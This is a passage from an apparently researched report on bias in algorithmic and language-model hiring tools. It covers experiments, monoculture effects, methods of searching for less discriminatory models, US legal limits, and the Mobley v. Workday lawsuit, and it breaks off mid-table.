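The argument depends on access to the algorithm and the data used to train it. Kleinberg and colleagues want the law to require developers to store the training data and every other component, and they warn that without such safeguards discrimination could become even harder to detect than it is now. New York City's experience is discouraging, since few employers there have published even their selection rates. With a commercial language model, an employer can rerun the model as often as it likes but usually cannot examine the text the model was trained on or the ratings used in post-training.

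Kleinberg and colleagues also argue that better predictions can help disadvantaged groups even if nobody designs the model to do so. They cite research on New York bail decisions that found ranking defendants by predicted risk would in principle let courts jail 42 per cent fewer people with no increase in crime. Black and Hispanic people would gain most because they made up nine in ten jail inmates.

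### Cowgill's experiment with software engineers

A model trained on biased decisions can be less biased than the people who made them. Cowgill (2020), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, attributes this to inconsistent human judgement. Recruiters who usually reject a certain kind of applicant sometimes make an exception, perhaps because of their mood that day, and those exceptions show how such applicants perform.

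Suppose recruiters repeatedly choose whether to interview a graduate of a famous college, who has a 30 per cent chance of passing, or a graduate of an obscure one, who has a 60 per cent chance. The files record a success for anyone who passes and a failure for everyone else, including people who were never interviewed. The table covers 1,000 such choices.

| Recruiters pick the obscure college | Successes, obscure college | Successes, famous college | The model prefers |
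|---|---|---|---|
| 400 times | 240 | 180 | Obscure college |
| 200 times | 120 | 240 | Famous college |

With 400 exceptions, the model learns to select the stronger candidates whom recruiters usually passed over. With 200, it learns the recruiters' bias and applies it every time, so graduates of obscure colleges go from a fifth of the interviews to none. In this example, the result changes when exceptions reach one in three. The model learns the bias in large part because people without interviews are recorded as failures. Among those interviewed, the pass rates are 60 and 30 per cent in both rows.

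Cowgill tested a model of this kind at a large company hiring software engineers. The model was trained on several years of applications to predict who would get an offer. Of about 40,000 new applicants, it gave roughly 800 at least a 10 per cent chance of an offer. The company automatically interviewed a random half of these and left the other half to its recruiters. Neither the interviewers nor the candidates knew about the experiment.

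Candidates whom only the model selected were 14 per cent more likely to pass the interview than those whom both the model and the recruiters selected, and 18 per cent more likely to accept an offer. Cowgill reports that the model increased the hiring of women, racial minorities and graduates of less selective colleges. This finding matters most here, but the evidence for it is thin because the section on group differences in the March 2020 draft is blank. The experiment is much stronger evidence that recruiters were overlooking good candidates than that the model narrowed gaps by race or sex.

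### Two algorithms at the same firm

*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024) gives figures by race and sex. It studied 88,666 applications to a Fortune 500 company for jobs in fields such as consulting and data science. The company's recruiters rejected 95 per cent of applicants on the résumé alone, yet only one interview in ten led to a hire. The researchers trained two models on applications from 2016 and 2017 and had each select as many 2018–19 applicants for interview as the recruiters had.

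One model used supervised learning, the ordinary method of predicting an outcome from past examples. It ranked applicants by their predicted chance of being hired if interviewed. The other added a bonus for uncertainty:

score = predicted chance of being hired + 1.96 × exploration bonus

The bonus is larger for people whose features are rare in the training data. For example, two applicants might each have a predicted chance of 0.20. One resembles many past interviewees and has a bonus of 0.02, so the score is 0.24. The other resembles few and has a bonus of 0.10, so the score is 0.40. The firm interviews the second applicant and learns from the result, which addresses the problem of selective labels.

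| | Recruiters | Supervised learning | Exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and Hispanic share of those selected | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
| Women's share of those selected | 34% | 41% | 38% |
| Share of those selected whom the firm would hire | 10% | 32% | 27% |

Black and Hispanic people made up about 13 per cent of the applicants. Their impact ratio compared with everyone else was roughly 0.69 under the recruiters and 0.29 under supervised learning. Supervised learning made the racial disparity much worse, while also improving women's chances and tripling the hiring rate.

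Exploration reversed the racial disparity but did not produce equal rates. The other applicants now had an impact ratio of about 0.47, and the Asian share of interviews fell from 57 to 43 per cent. The model also used race, ethnicity and sex directly, which would invite a claim of disparate treatment. When Li and colleagues removed those features, Black and Hispanic applicants received 14 per cent of interviews, close to their share of applicants, and the hiring rate fell only slightly.

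The hiring rates for the two models are estimates, because nobody interviewed the applicants whom only a model selected. Li and colleagues inferred their prospects from similar applicants who did get interviews. The estimates would be misleading if recruiters had spotted weaknesses that weren't in the data. But the firm assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and people who got past the strictest recruiters did no better at interview than those who got past the most lenient. The recruiters therefore do not seem to have known much that wasn't in the models' data.

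The training label is a more basic limitation, because both models learned to select applicants the firm's own interviewers would approve, whether or not those interviewers were biased. Only 296 people in the training data had performance ratings, too few to show whether the models found better workers.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Recruiters are sometimes fairer than algorithms. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) compares three ways of finding candidates on a real recruitment platform: manual searches of a CV database by recruiters, automated matching, and a mixture of the two. The recruiters' lists were fairer by gender than those from automated matching alone, and results were fairer when recruiters deliberated more. At the firm that Li and colleagues studied, however, both models selected more women than the recruiters did. Whether algorithms or recruiters are more unequal evidently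 depends on the tool, the recruiters and the time they have.

*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026) reports an experiment that randomly assigned 70,000 job applicants to interviews with human recruiters or an AI voice agent. Human recruiters then evaluated every interview and decided whom to hire. Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12 per cent more likely to get an offer, and those hired were no less productive. The researchers credit interviews that were more consistent but still responsive to each applicant. The jobs were entry-level customer service posts in the Philippines, according to ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025). *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of the field, adds that some applicants refused the AI interview or had technical trouble. A higher overall offer rate does not show that any gap between groups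 narrowed. Because people made the hiring decisions, the experiment tests the use of AI to gather information about applicants, not to select them.

*Better Together* (2025) suggests that reports on AI interviews change who gets chosen. Recruiters who saw a report picked applicants with weaker résumé scores but stronger AI-assessed skills. That could help people without a conventional career. But in one experiment, only 1,108 of the 4,323 applicants invited to the interview completed it. If some groups drop out more than others, the interview could create a disparity before anyone is scored.

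For women, AI may instead reduce inequality in hiring. In field experiments by the economist Mallory Avery and co-authors, the gender gap in completed applications was smaller when AI assessed the applicants, and their survey suggests that women expected less bias from it. Giving human evaluators the AI's scores also closed a gap in ratings that had disadvantaged women. The researchers calculated that the tool would produce less gender diversity than hiring without AI only if it were substantially biased against women.

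### One model at many employers

Each of these studies covers a single employer or platform. If many employers use the same model, it can make the same mistake about an applicant at each of them. Computer scientists call this arrangement algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with a crop so uniform that a single disease can destroy it.

Suppose a qualified person applies to ten employers, each of which wrongly rejects 30 per cent of qualified applicants. The chance that all ten reject this person is about 6 in a million (0.3 to the tenth power) if the employers err independently, but 30 per cent if they all use copies of the same model.

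| | Ten independent screeners | Ten copies of one model |
|---|---|---|
| Average wrongful rejections per qualified applicant | 3 | 3 |
| Qualified applicants rejected by all ten | 0.0006% | 30% |
| Qualified applicants accepted by all ten | 2.8% | 70% |

An audit of any single employer would find the same error rate whether employers screen independently or all use copies of one system. But the choice affects the gap between groups. If screeners wrongly reject 30 per cent of qualified applicants in one group and 40 per cent in another, and their errors are independent, about one in 9,500 qualified members of the second group would be rejected by all ten employers. If the employers use copies of one system, all ten would reject the same 40 per cent, ten points more than in the first group.

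Employers may lose too. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that two firms can both be right to adopt a more accurate algorithm but still hire worse people overall than if both had kept their own recruiters. In their model, the firms take turns in a random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate remaining on its list.

A made-up case shows how. Two firms each hire one of three candidates, two equally good and one weak. Each firm's recruiters rank the weak candidate first 10 per cent of the time and second 50 per cent. The algorithm is more accurate, because it never ranks the weak candidate first and ranks them second 44 per cent of the time. If both firms use it, the second firm to hire takes the second name on the same list, so the weak candidate gets a job 44 per cent of the time. If both firms use their own recruiters, the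 figure is 41.5 per cent, because the second firm ranks the remaining candidates independently. Yet neither firm gains by switching back to recruiters while the other keeps the algorithm. If each firm is equally likely to hire first, the one that switched would hire the weak candidate 22.5 per cent of the time instead of 22.

The size of this loss depends on how the market is modelled. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) finds no serious risk to overall welfare in the hiring markets it analyses, but leaves open how large the loss can be in other models of monoculture.

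*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) raises a different objection, that employers with a fixed number of vacancies still fill them all when they share a ranking. Once the first employer has hired its favourite, the next hires from further down the list, so the same number of people end up without a job as under separate rankings. This weakens the calculation above, which counts rejections at a fixed pass mark. But a shared ranking may change who ends up without a job, and the paper accepts that this would be especially concerning if those people came disproportionately from one race or gender.

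### How much real tools agree

Employers rarely use exact copies. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) proposed a measure, outcome homogenisation, for systems that have only some parts in common. It is the share of people whom every system fails, divided by the share expected if the failures were independent. A value of 1 means the failures overlap no more than they would by chance. The ten copies in the example above have a value of 0.3 ÷ 0.3¹⁰, or about 50,000.

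In experiments with census and credit data, models trained on the same examples generally failed the same people more often than models trained on different samples from the same source. Building models on a shared large model gave mixed results, and with photographs it produced less overlap in failures than training from scratch. The overlap was stronger for individuals than for racial groups, so an audit by race could miss it.

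*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records from pymetrics, a hiring vendor that scored applicants on how they played online games. The data cover 4.2 million applications to 156 employers from 2018 to 2022. For each job, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees from people chosen at random from its database, and it tried to remove disparities from every model.

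Across all applications, the models recommended 52.5 per cent of Black applicants and 58.3 per cent of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. But of the 772 positions with enough data, 10.6 per cent had a statistically significant ratio below four-fifths for Black applicants, after a correction for the number of comparisons.

Among people who applied to ten positions, the models rejected 4 per cent from all ten. On average, the models rejected 41.8 per cent of applications. If those decisions had been independent, only about one person in 6,000 would have been rejected from all ten. The researchers ran every applicant through every model, which no one could do with human recruiters. Every applicant would have received a recommendation from at least one model. But people would have needed to apply to 25 positions to bring the rate of total rejection below 0.1 per cent, compared with 10 if the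 decisions had been independent.

Bommasani and colleagues took their human benchmark from a field experiment by Kline and colleagues, in which the number of applicants rejected by every employer closely matched what independent decisions would produce. The comparison somewhat favours the humans because Kline's applicants were fictitious and similarly qualified, while real applicants differ in ability, which gives competent employers more reason to agree.

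Language models could spread the same judgements further. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) simulates firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants. Firms that used different models from the same company shut out slightly more people than firms that chose models at random, but far fewer than firms that all used the same model. Using different models therefore helps, even when their makers use similar methods.

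Post-training may make different models' hiring decisions more alike. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, had ten openly available models choose between pairs of candidates for jobs in 76 occupations, before and after post-training. The share of candidates whom all the models rejected rose from 5.6 to 17.3 per cent. Much of the new agreement probably came from better judgement of skills and degrees. But post-trained models were also 3.6 per cent less likely to call back older applicants, and eight of the ten models showed this shift. The share of candidates rejected by every model ranged from 12.2 to 21.7 per cent across groups defined by race, sex and age, and age accounted for most of the difference.

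### Inherited, new and chosen disparities

A disparity is inherited if the recruiters would have produced it anyway. Inspecting the model alone cannot establish whether they would have. Cowgill points out that a model may mark down inexperienced applicants and still help them, if recruiters marked them down more. Similarly, Amazon's tool penalized the word "women's", which shows that it was biased, but not that women would have fared worse under it than under Amazon's recruiters.

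Other disparities have no clear source in the decisions that a tool replaces. Employers favoured white names on average, while most of the recent language models that Gao and colleagues tested favoured Black ones. The age penalty that Bone and colleagues found appeared only after post-training, though older applicants may face a similar penalty from human recruiters. Monoculture can also turn one employer's mistake into a rejection by every employer that uses the same model, even if the model is no more biased than the average recruiter.

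The results from Li and colleagues bear most directly on the claim that disparity arises by default. They found no sign that any vendor used exploration. Supervised learning, the usual method, cut the Black and Hispanic share of interviews by more than half. These findings support the claim for race at this firm. But the same model raised the share of women, so the claim needs to specify a group and a comparison. The disparity also depended on the choice of method. Black and Hispanic applicants made up 4.2 per cent of those selected by one standard method and 24.3 per cent of those selected by another using the same records. Both methods would have given the firm more hires per interview than its recruiters did.

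## Ways to reduce the disparity, and what they cost

Exploration, the method Li and colleagues tested, changed the disparity without changing the records. Developers can also change what a predictive model learns from, how training weighs its mistakes and where the cut-off falls, or they can train many models and pick one. Language models need different methods because employers seldom train their own. American law forbids some of the methods that work best in theory.

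### Better labels and reweighted data

Changing the label, which is what a model is trained to predict, can alter its output more than any adjustment to the model itself. Researchers showed this with the health-cost program when they replaced costs with chronic conditions. A new label does not always require new data. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) describes models trained on American tax records to choose whom to audit. Predicting how much money an audit would recover, instead of whether the taxpayer had committed fraud, reduced the disparity using records already on file. An employer could likewise try predicting sales instead of ratings, if it has records of both.

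Reweighting keeps the label and changes how much each record counts in training. A common formula is

weight = (group's share of records × outcome's share of records) ÷ share of records with both

In the earlier example, managers approved 400 of 1,000 applicants from group A and 300 of 1,000 from group B. Approved members of B make up 15 per cent of the files. If approval had nothing to do with group, they would make up 0.50 × 0.35, or 17.5 per cent, so each gets a weight of 17.5 ÷ 15, or 1.17. Approved members of A get 0.875. Once every record has its weight, both groups have a weighted approval rate of 35 per cent.

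This does not help B. The model still scores qualified club members above qualified non-members, at 0.74 and 0.67 instead of 0.76 and 0.64. The employer fills its 500 places from the highest score down, so every place still goes to a member and the impact ratio stays at 0.25. The weights work if the employer calculates them among qualified applicants only. Members and non-members then both score 0.70, and a random draw gives each group 250 places. But an employer that knows who was qualified could train the model to predict that instead of the managers' approvals.

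### Constraints and cut-offs

A training constraint makes the disparity part of what the computer tries to minimise:

training score = error rate + λ × gap in selection rates

Suppose an employer scores each model by adding its error rate to λ times its gap between groups, and prefers the lower score. One model errs on 20 per cent of applicants and has a 12-point gap, and another errs on 21 per cent and has a 4-point gap. If λ is 0.05, the first model has the lower score, 0.206 against 0.212. If λ is 0.25, the second does, with 0.220 against 0.230. No formula can determine the right λ, because it depends on how much accuracy the employer would give up for a smaller gap.

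A disparity removed during training can return when new people apply. Although pymetrics tried to remove disparities from every model it built, about one in ten of the positions with enough data still had an impact ratio significantly below four-fifths for Black applicants.

Changing cut-offs does not require retraining the model. In the earlier example of two bell curves, a strict cut-off passed 10 per cent of A and 5.7 per cent of B. Lowering the cut-off for B alone by 0.3 standard deviations would pass 10 per cent of each. But it would also pass people from B with scores that would fail people from A, which American employers are not allowed to do. They are allowed to lower the cut-off for everyone, which raises the impact ratio, but they would then have to interview far more people, and the disparity could return at the interview.

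### Equally accurate models that select different people

In practice, many models can predict the same outcome about equally well. Computer scientists call this model multiplicity. Retraining on a different sample of the records, starting from a different random number or dropping a feature can produce a model that is about as accurate but makes mistakes about different people.

Suppose an employer tests two models on 100 men and 100 women, and half of each group is qualified.

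| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Men selected | 60 | 50 |
| Qualified men among them | 45 | 40 |
| Women selected | 36 | 46 |
| Qualified women among them | 33 | 38 |
| Correct decisions out of 200 | 160 | 160 |
| Impact ratio | 0.60 | 0.92 |

Each model selects 96 people, of whom 78 are qualified, so the employer has no business reason to prefer Model 1. The models differ only in how their errors are split between men and women. Model 1 wrongly rejects 5 men and 17 women, while Model 2 wrongly rejects 10 men and 12 women, which makes Model 2 a less discriminatory alternative.

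An employer that looks only at accuracy could pick any of several equally accurate models. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) notes that one drawn at random may discriminate significantly more than the least discriminatory of them. Black and colleagues conclude that employers, lenders and landlords should have a legal duty to make a reasonable search for less discriminatory alternatives before they use a model with a disparate impact. Rejected applicants don't have the data or computers to do this search themselves. Developers already compare many versions to find the most accurate, so recording each version's selection rates as well would add little work.

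Some researchers claim that an equally accurate but less discriminatory model "almost always exists", but they are more cautious about how much it can reduce the disparity. The reduction comes from redistributing a model's errors, so there is little room for improvement when a model makes few errors, even if its disparity is large.

### What searches have found

Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, tried the simplest kind of search. They retrained a model 100 times, chose the version with the smallest gap in selection rates on one set of data, and measured it on another set. The table shows their results for a public dataset where the task is to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. Utility is the share of true positives that the model selects minus a penalty for false positives. Changes are in hundredths, relative to the average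 of the 100 models.

| Model | What varied | Change in gap | Change in utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | Training sample | −4.5 | −1.1 (n.s.) |
| Logistic regression | Training sample | −1.7 | −1.9 |
| Random forest | Training sample | −1.0 | +1.2 |
| Random forest | Random seed | −0.6 | +1.3 |

The search reduced the gap every time, but mostly by a point or two. It made no significant difference on a second, much smaller dataset about credit, where the gap was already tiny. These modest gains came from a crude method that never changed the label or the features.

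The search also often missed the best model. With the random forest and new training samples, the version that looked most equal in testing was the most equal on fresh data only 37 per cent of the time. An employer acting in good faith will therefore sometimes reject a model that later proves fairer, and Laufer and colleagues doubt that courts should punish the employer for that.

Another difficulty is that someone who already has the results can always write a rule that looks perfect, such as "accept everyone in the old files who did well, and everyone in the new files". This rule is perfectly accurate on the old data and produces no disparity on the new data, but it is useless. The researchers propose that an alternative should count only if a court can reasonably expect it to be as accurate as the original, with a significantly smaller disparity, on people neither side has seen.

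Black and colleagues describe a search for a less discriminatory model at Upstart, an American company that uses machine learning to assess borrowers. Upstart agreed to let an independent monitor examine its model, and the monitor found significantly lower approval rates for Black applicants than for white ones. The monitor then looked for alternatives by trying every subset of the model's features and adjusting its settings. It treated models as equally accurate if they fell within the margin of uncertainty of Upstart's performance measure, and several of these had a smaller disparity. Upstart disagreed, saying the monitor's approach would unacceptably compromise accuracy, and declined to adopt it. The process had taken most of two years, and Upstart had changed its model before the monitor could recommend a replacement.

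### When to stop looking

Sceptics object that a search for a better model could go on forever. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, answer with a rule for stopping. After training t models, the developer calculates a ceiling on how much the next one can be expected to help:

ceiling = smallest gap so far × [1 − ((t − 1) ÷ δ + 1)^(−1 ÷ (t − 1))]

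The part in square brackets is an upper limit on the chance that the next model beats the best one so far, and δ is the risk the developer accepts that this limit is wrong. With a smallest gap of 5 percentage points and a δ of 0.05, the ceiling is 0.56 points after 60 models and 0.05 points after 1,000. The developer stops when the ceiling falls below the improvement that would justify the cost of training another model, and can show the calculation to a court.

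The formula is conservative because it allows for a better model having no gap at all. In tests on public datasets, actual gains fell to hundredths of a per cent per extra model after about 60 models, and in several cases were extremely small after fewer than 10. Such a search therefore takes little computing for the fairly simple models that most employers would train.

The rule leaves two loopholes. The developer decides how much a smaller disparity is worth, so a developer who values it little can stop almost immediately. The guarantee also covers only one way of training. A developer could train a thousand models to predict a biased manager's ratings and pass the test without trying a better label. For this reason, Hays and colleagues present the rule as one part of a wider search.

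Applicants who sue have a harder task, because they must show without the employer's data that an alternative exists. According to *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (2025), investigators lack efficient methods for finding one. In *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints*, Cen, Karthik and colleagues (2025) suggest estimating the smallest gap achievable at each level of accuracy instead of building the alternative. These points form a curve called the Pareto frontier. The claimant trains as few as seven small models, fits the curve to them and projects it to the size of the employer's model. If the employer's model lies well away from the curve, better ones exist. The employer must still provide a sample of the training data and the model's approximate size, and the experiments used synthetic data, so courts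 have no reason yet to treat the projection as settled.

### Accuracy against equality

Because equally accurate models can differ in their disparities (model multiplicity), it can be possible to reduce disparity without losing accuracy, but reducing it further must eventually make the model less accurate. If 50 per cent of group A and 30 per cent of group B are qualified, a perfectly accurate tool selects those same percentages, and any change that narrows the gap means rejecting someone qualified or selecting someone unqualified.

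Laufer and colleagues worked out when equalising selection rates must make a tool less useful. Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 people, of whom 500 in A and 300 in B are qualified, and utility is the share of qualified people selected minus the share of unqualified people selected. A perfect tool has a utility of 1. Equalising its selection rates with the smallest loss of utility means adding 200 of the 1,200 unqualified people, all from B, which lowers utility by 200 ÷ 1,200 to 0.83. Any tool with a utility of 0.83 or less therefore has, in theory, an equally useful alternative with no gap. The tool in the section on outcome audits selected 640 of the 800 qualified people and 160 of the unqualified, for a utility of 0.80 − 0.13, or 0.67, so in theory its gap could be closed without any loss of utility.

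An employer may be unable to build that alternative, because the calculation assumes that someone knows who is qualified, while a real model has to predict this from its features. In the search results above, utility fell for logistic regression as the gap shrank, but rose for the random forest. The proof shows that a disparity is not mathematically necessary, but it does not show that a given team could have avoided it.

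Part of the apparent loss of accuracy can also come from the label. In the worked example, the label is managers' approval, so dropping club membership makes the model worse at predicting approvals but no worse at finding qualified people. A report that equality lowers accuracy by two points therefore means little until someone checks what the model was predicting.

The evidence so far suggests that an employer can often make a first reduction in the disparity with little or no loss of performance, but that full equality requires a larger sacrifice in performance as the tool improves. Nearly all of this evidence comes from public data on income, credit and housing. Laufer and colleagues call for studies in real hiring, where nobody has yet measured the costs or benefits of searching for a less discriminatory tool.

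### The ban on adjusted scores, and *Ricci*

The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust the scores of employment tests, use different cut-offs or otherwise alter the results because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Congress was responding to "race norming", in which public employment offices reported an applicant's score on an aptitude test as a percentile within the applicant's racial group. Two people with the same answers could receive different scores. Separate cut-offs for groups A and B would likewise give people with the same answers different results. Whether a résumé screener's score is an employment "test" is debatable, but an employer that adjusted it by race would face a claim of disparate treatment either way.

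*Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) limits what an employer can do once it has seen the results of a test. The Supreme Court held that New Haven could not discard its promotion exam results just because it feared a disparate impact suit. The city needed strong evidence that it would lose such a suit, either because the exams were not related to the job or because it had refused an equally valid alternative with a smaller disparity. Unequal pass rates did not prove either. The Court also noted that candidates had spent time and money preparing for the exams. But it said that Title VII allows an employer to consider, before it gives a test, how to design one that offers everyone a fair opportunity.

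That remark matters for model selection because it distinguishes a choice made in advance from one made after particular people have won or lost. An employer that compares Model 1 and Model 2 on old records can rely on it. An employer that runs Model 1 on this month's applicants, dislikes the result and runs them through Model 2 instead is in a position much closer to New Haven's.

### Group data in design but not in decisions

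Most of the methods above require data on each past applicant's race or sex, even if the finished model never uses it. Lawyers disagree about whether this is allowed.

| Use of race or sex | Example | Position in American law |
|---|---|---|
| To decide about a person | A lower cut-off for women | Unlawful |
| To shape the model in training | A penalty on the gap in selection rates | Uncertain |
| To compare finished models | Choosing Model 2 over Model 1 | Disputed, but with better support |

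Black and colleagues defend comparing models to reduce disparities. In 2023 the Supreme Court struck down race-conscious university admissions in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard*, partly because race could decide whether an individual applicant was admitted. They argue that a developer who compares models makes no decision about any individual and applies the same model to everyone. They add that the case rested on a constitutional guarantee that does not bind private employers directly, while Title VII already requires employers to avoid unnecessary disparities. They concede that training a model to equalise selection rates may raise legal concerns.

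The opposing argument concerns motive. Model 2 rejects five qualified men whom Model 1 would have selected, and the employer chose Model 2 because of its effect on women. In the Office of Legal Counsel's view, that purpose would make the choice intentional discrimination, even though nobody could have named the five men beforehand.

The first position fits the statute better, because an employer can recognise a less discriminatory alternative only by comparing groups. Courts could still narrow the practice, and the government is withdrawing support for related practices. National Law Review's *EEOC Proposes to Rescind Employer Voluntary Affirmative Action Plan Guidance* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the EEOC proposed rescinding a 1979 rule on when employers may voluntarily act to correct an imbalance. An employer that relied on the rule in good faith may be able to cite it as a defence.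 Rescinding it would not overturn two Supreme Court decisions, from 1979 and 1987, that allow some voluntary plans.

### Hiding identity and giving instructions

An employer that uses a commercial language model cannot change its training, so it usually starts by changing the input. Software can strip names, pronouns and titles from a résumé before the model processes it. This works best when the record states identity outright. Kitahara and Yamaguchi found that an explicit label of race or sex was the main cause of bias in the six small models they tested. Real résumés are harder, because wording alone can change a model's output, as it did with salary estimates in an experiment by Keita and colleagues. Deleting colleges, memberships and adjectives that suggest identity would hide more, but it would also remove information an employer has good reason to consider.

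The next easiest control is an instruction in the prompt. Karvonen and Marks tried four, ranging from a short reminder of discrimination law to a detailed statement of fair hiring principles. With a simple prompt, all four of the openly available models they tested had racial gaps below 2 percentage points. Adding details about a company while keeping the same instructions raised the gap for one model, Mistral Small 24B, from 2 points to 11. The gap also varied with the choice of instruction, and reached 15 points in some combinations of model, context and wording.

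Gerszberg and colleagues tested two other requests on models from 2023 and 2024. One told the model to uphold diversity, equity and inclusion by judging everyone fairly, and the other asked for reasons. Neither reliably reduced the differences between men and women. Asking for reasons also lowered the chance that a model would hire any given candidate by 15 to 40 per cent, which can worsen the impact ratio even if the gap in percentage points stays the same.

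Prompt instructions do sometimes work. Keita and colleagues cite *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening* (2024) as a case in which such instructions reduced bias against disabled applicants. An employer can't assume its own prompt will do the same without testing it where it will be used.

### Further training

Developers can go further and retrain the model. For hiring, they could show it pairs of résumés that differ only in the name and reward it for treating both alike. Evidence from general post-training suggests this could go wrong. The model may improve only on the kind of question it was trained on, as Llama 3 70B did when it became less biased on direct questions but more biased in word pairing. It may also overcorrect, as seems to have happened with the models that now favour women and Black applicants.

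### Editing a model's internal activity

Karvonen and Marks proposed a control that acts inside the model while it reads. At each layer, a language model represents what it has read as a vector. The researchers fed models made-up texts about white and Black people and about men and women, and averaged the vectors for each group. The difference between two averages gives a direction, u, along which the model's activity varies with race or sex. (They first rescaled the numbers so that a few very large ones would not dominate.) They then took the midpoint between the two groups along that direction, b, and moved every new vector v to it:

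edited v = v − (v · u − b) × u

Here v · u is how far v lies along the direction. If texts about white people average 4 and texts about Black people average 2, the midpoint is 3. For a résumé with a value of 3.8 and another with a value of 2.1, the edit changes both values to 3 and leaves the rest of each vector the same. It applies at every layer and to every word.

In the realistic settings where instructions had failed, this reduced the gaps to under 1 point in most cases and under 2.5 in all. It also worked on résumés where the college was the only clue to race, although the researchers had found the direction using texts that stated race or implied it with names. This is the best result here for any control on language models. Karvonen and Marks describe an earlier attempt by Nguyen and Tan that cut bias by about half and worked poorly on new prompts.

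The cost varied between models. The table gives scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Model | Before the edit | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | −0.1 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | −0.5 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | −1.1 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | −3.7 |

A cruder version of the edit that erased the direction entirely left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. In models that initially showed no bias, the edit changed the share of applicants accepted by at most 1.8 percentage points.

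Only someone with access to a model's internals can make the edit, so an employer using GPT or Claude would depend on the developer to make it. The experiments covered two races and two sexes. Above all, the edit removes only unequal treatment of applicants with equal records, so it would not help with a penalty for employment gaps.

### Human review

Many employers rely on a person to catch the software's errors. In one survey, 80 per cent of organisations using AI hiring tools said they do not reject applicants without human review, according to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025).

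Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested how well this works. They recruited 528 people online and gave them four minutes per job to choose three of five candidates for interview. Four candidates were qualified: two white men and two Black, Asian or Hispanic men, with work histories that other participants had rated as similar. The fifth was plainly unsuitable. Choosing only qualified candidates therefore meant picking two from one group and one from the other. The researchers simulated the AI's advice, basing the moderate levels of bias on the behaviour of real models. The table shows how often people picked more white candidates, over 1,526 choices.

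| Advice from the tool | High-paid jobs | Low-paid jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended only white candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Mostly favoured white candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Favoured neither group | 49% | 54% |
| No advice | 49% | 41% |
| Mostly favoured the other group | 25% | 23% |
| Recommended only the other group | 9% | 14% |

When the tool's advice was moderately biased, people's choices did not differ significantly from its rate of about three in four. They resisted a little when the bias was total. Even participants who called the advice poor shifted their choices towards its recommendations by about 45 percentage points when the tool recommended only non-white candidates for well-paid jobs. Taking an implicit association test beforehand shifted choices against racial stereotypes by around 13 per cent, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

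The study's design made it easy to defer to the tool. The candidates were equally good, so following the tool never meant choosing a worse one, and participants had no job or colleagues at stake. Professional recruiters choosing between unequal candidates might defer less, but *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening* cites research in which even experienced recruiters who were sceptical of AI could end up accepting its feedback.

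A biased tool also does much of its harm in close calls between similar applicants, where a reviewer has the least reason to overrule it. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) notes that research on model multiplicity has generally not tested whether differences between models persist when people make the final decision. In this experiment, they persisted almost entirely. Having a person review the biased tool's output mostly did not change the outcome, but replacing the tool with an even-handed one did.

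## Who can be held liable, and who enforces the rules

An employer can replace a biased screening tool only if someone sells a fairer one, and vendors have more reason to build one if the applicants their software rejects can sue them. Congress wrote employment discrimination law mainly to regulate employers, employment agencies and unions. *Mobley v. Workday*, a lawsuit in San Francisco, tests whether that law also covers a company that sells hiring software. The judge has decided which claims may go ahead, but no court has ruled on whether Workday's tools discriminate.

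### Mobley's claims

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. In February 2023 he sued Workday, a California company whose software handles job applications for other firms. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform from 2017 onwards and that every employer turned him down. *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024) gives some of his examples. He applied for a job at Hewlett Packard with much the same requirements as the contract work he was already doing there, and he did not get it. Another time he applied at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection at 1:50 a.m. His résumé listed a 1995 degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black institution, which gave clues to his age and race.

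The plaintiffs allege that Workday trains its AI on data about employers' existing workforces, according to Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). If so, the tools could learn to prefer people who resemble current employees, much as Amazon's did. Workday disputes this, and said in a statement carried by Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) that its technology considers job qualifications and not "protected traits like race, age, or disability". That answers a claim of disparate treatment better than one of disparate impact, because a tool can have a disparate impact without considering those traits.

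### When a vendor counts as an employer

Judge Rita Lin dismissed Mobley's first complaint but let him amend it. In July 2024 she ruled on the new version.

| Claim or theory | Ruling | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Workday acts as the employers' agent | Allowed | Employers allegedly let its software reject and recommend applicants |
| Workday is an employment agency | Dismissed | It screens applicants but, on the facts alleged, does not find them |
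| Disparate impact by race, age and disability | Allowed | The number and timing of the rejections, with the alleged bias in the training data, made it plausible |
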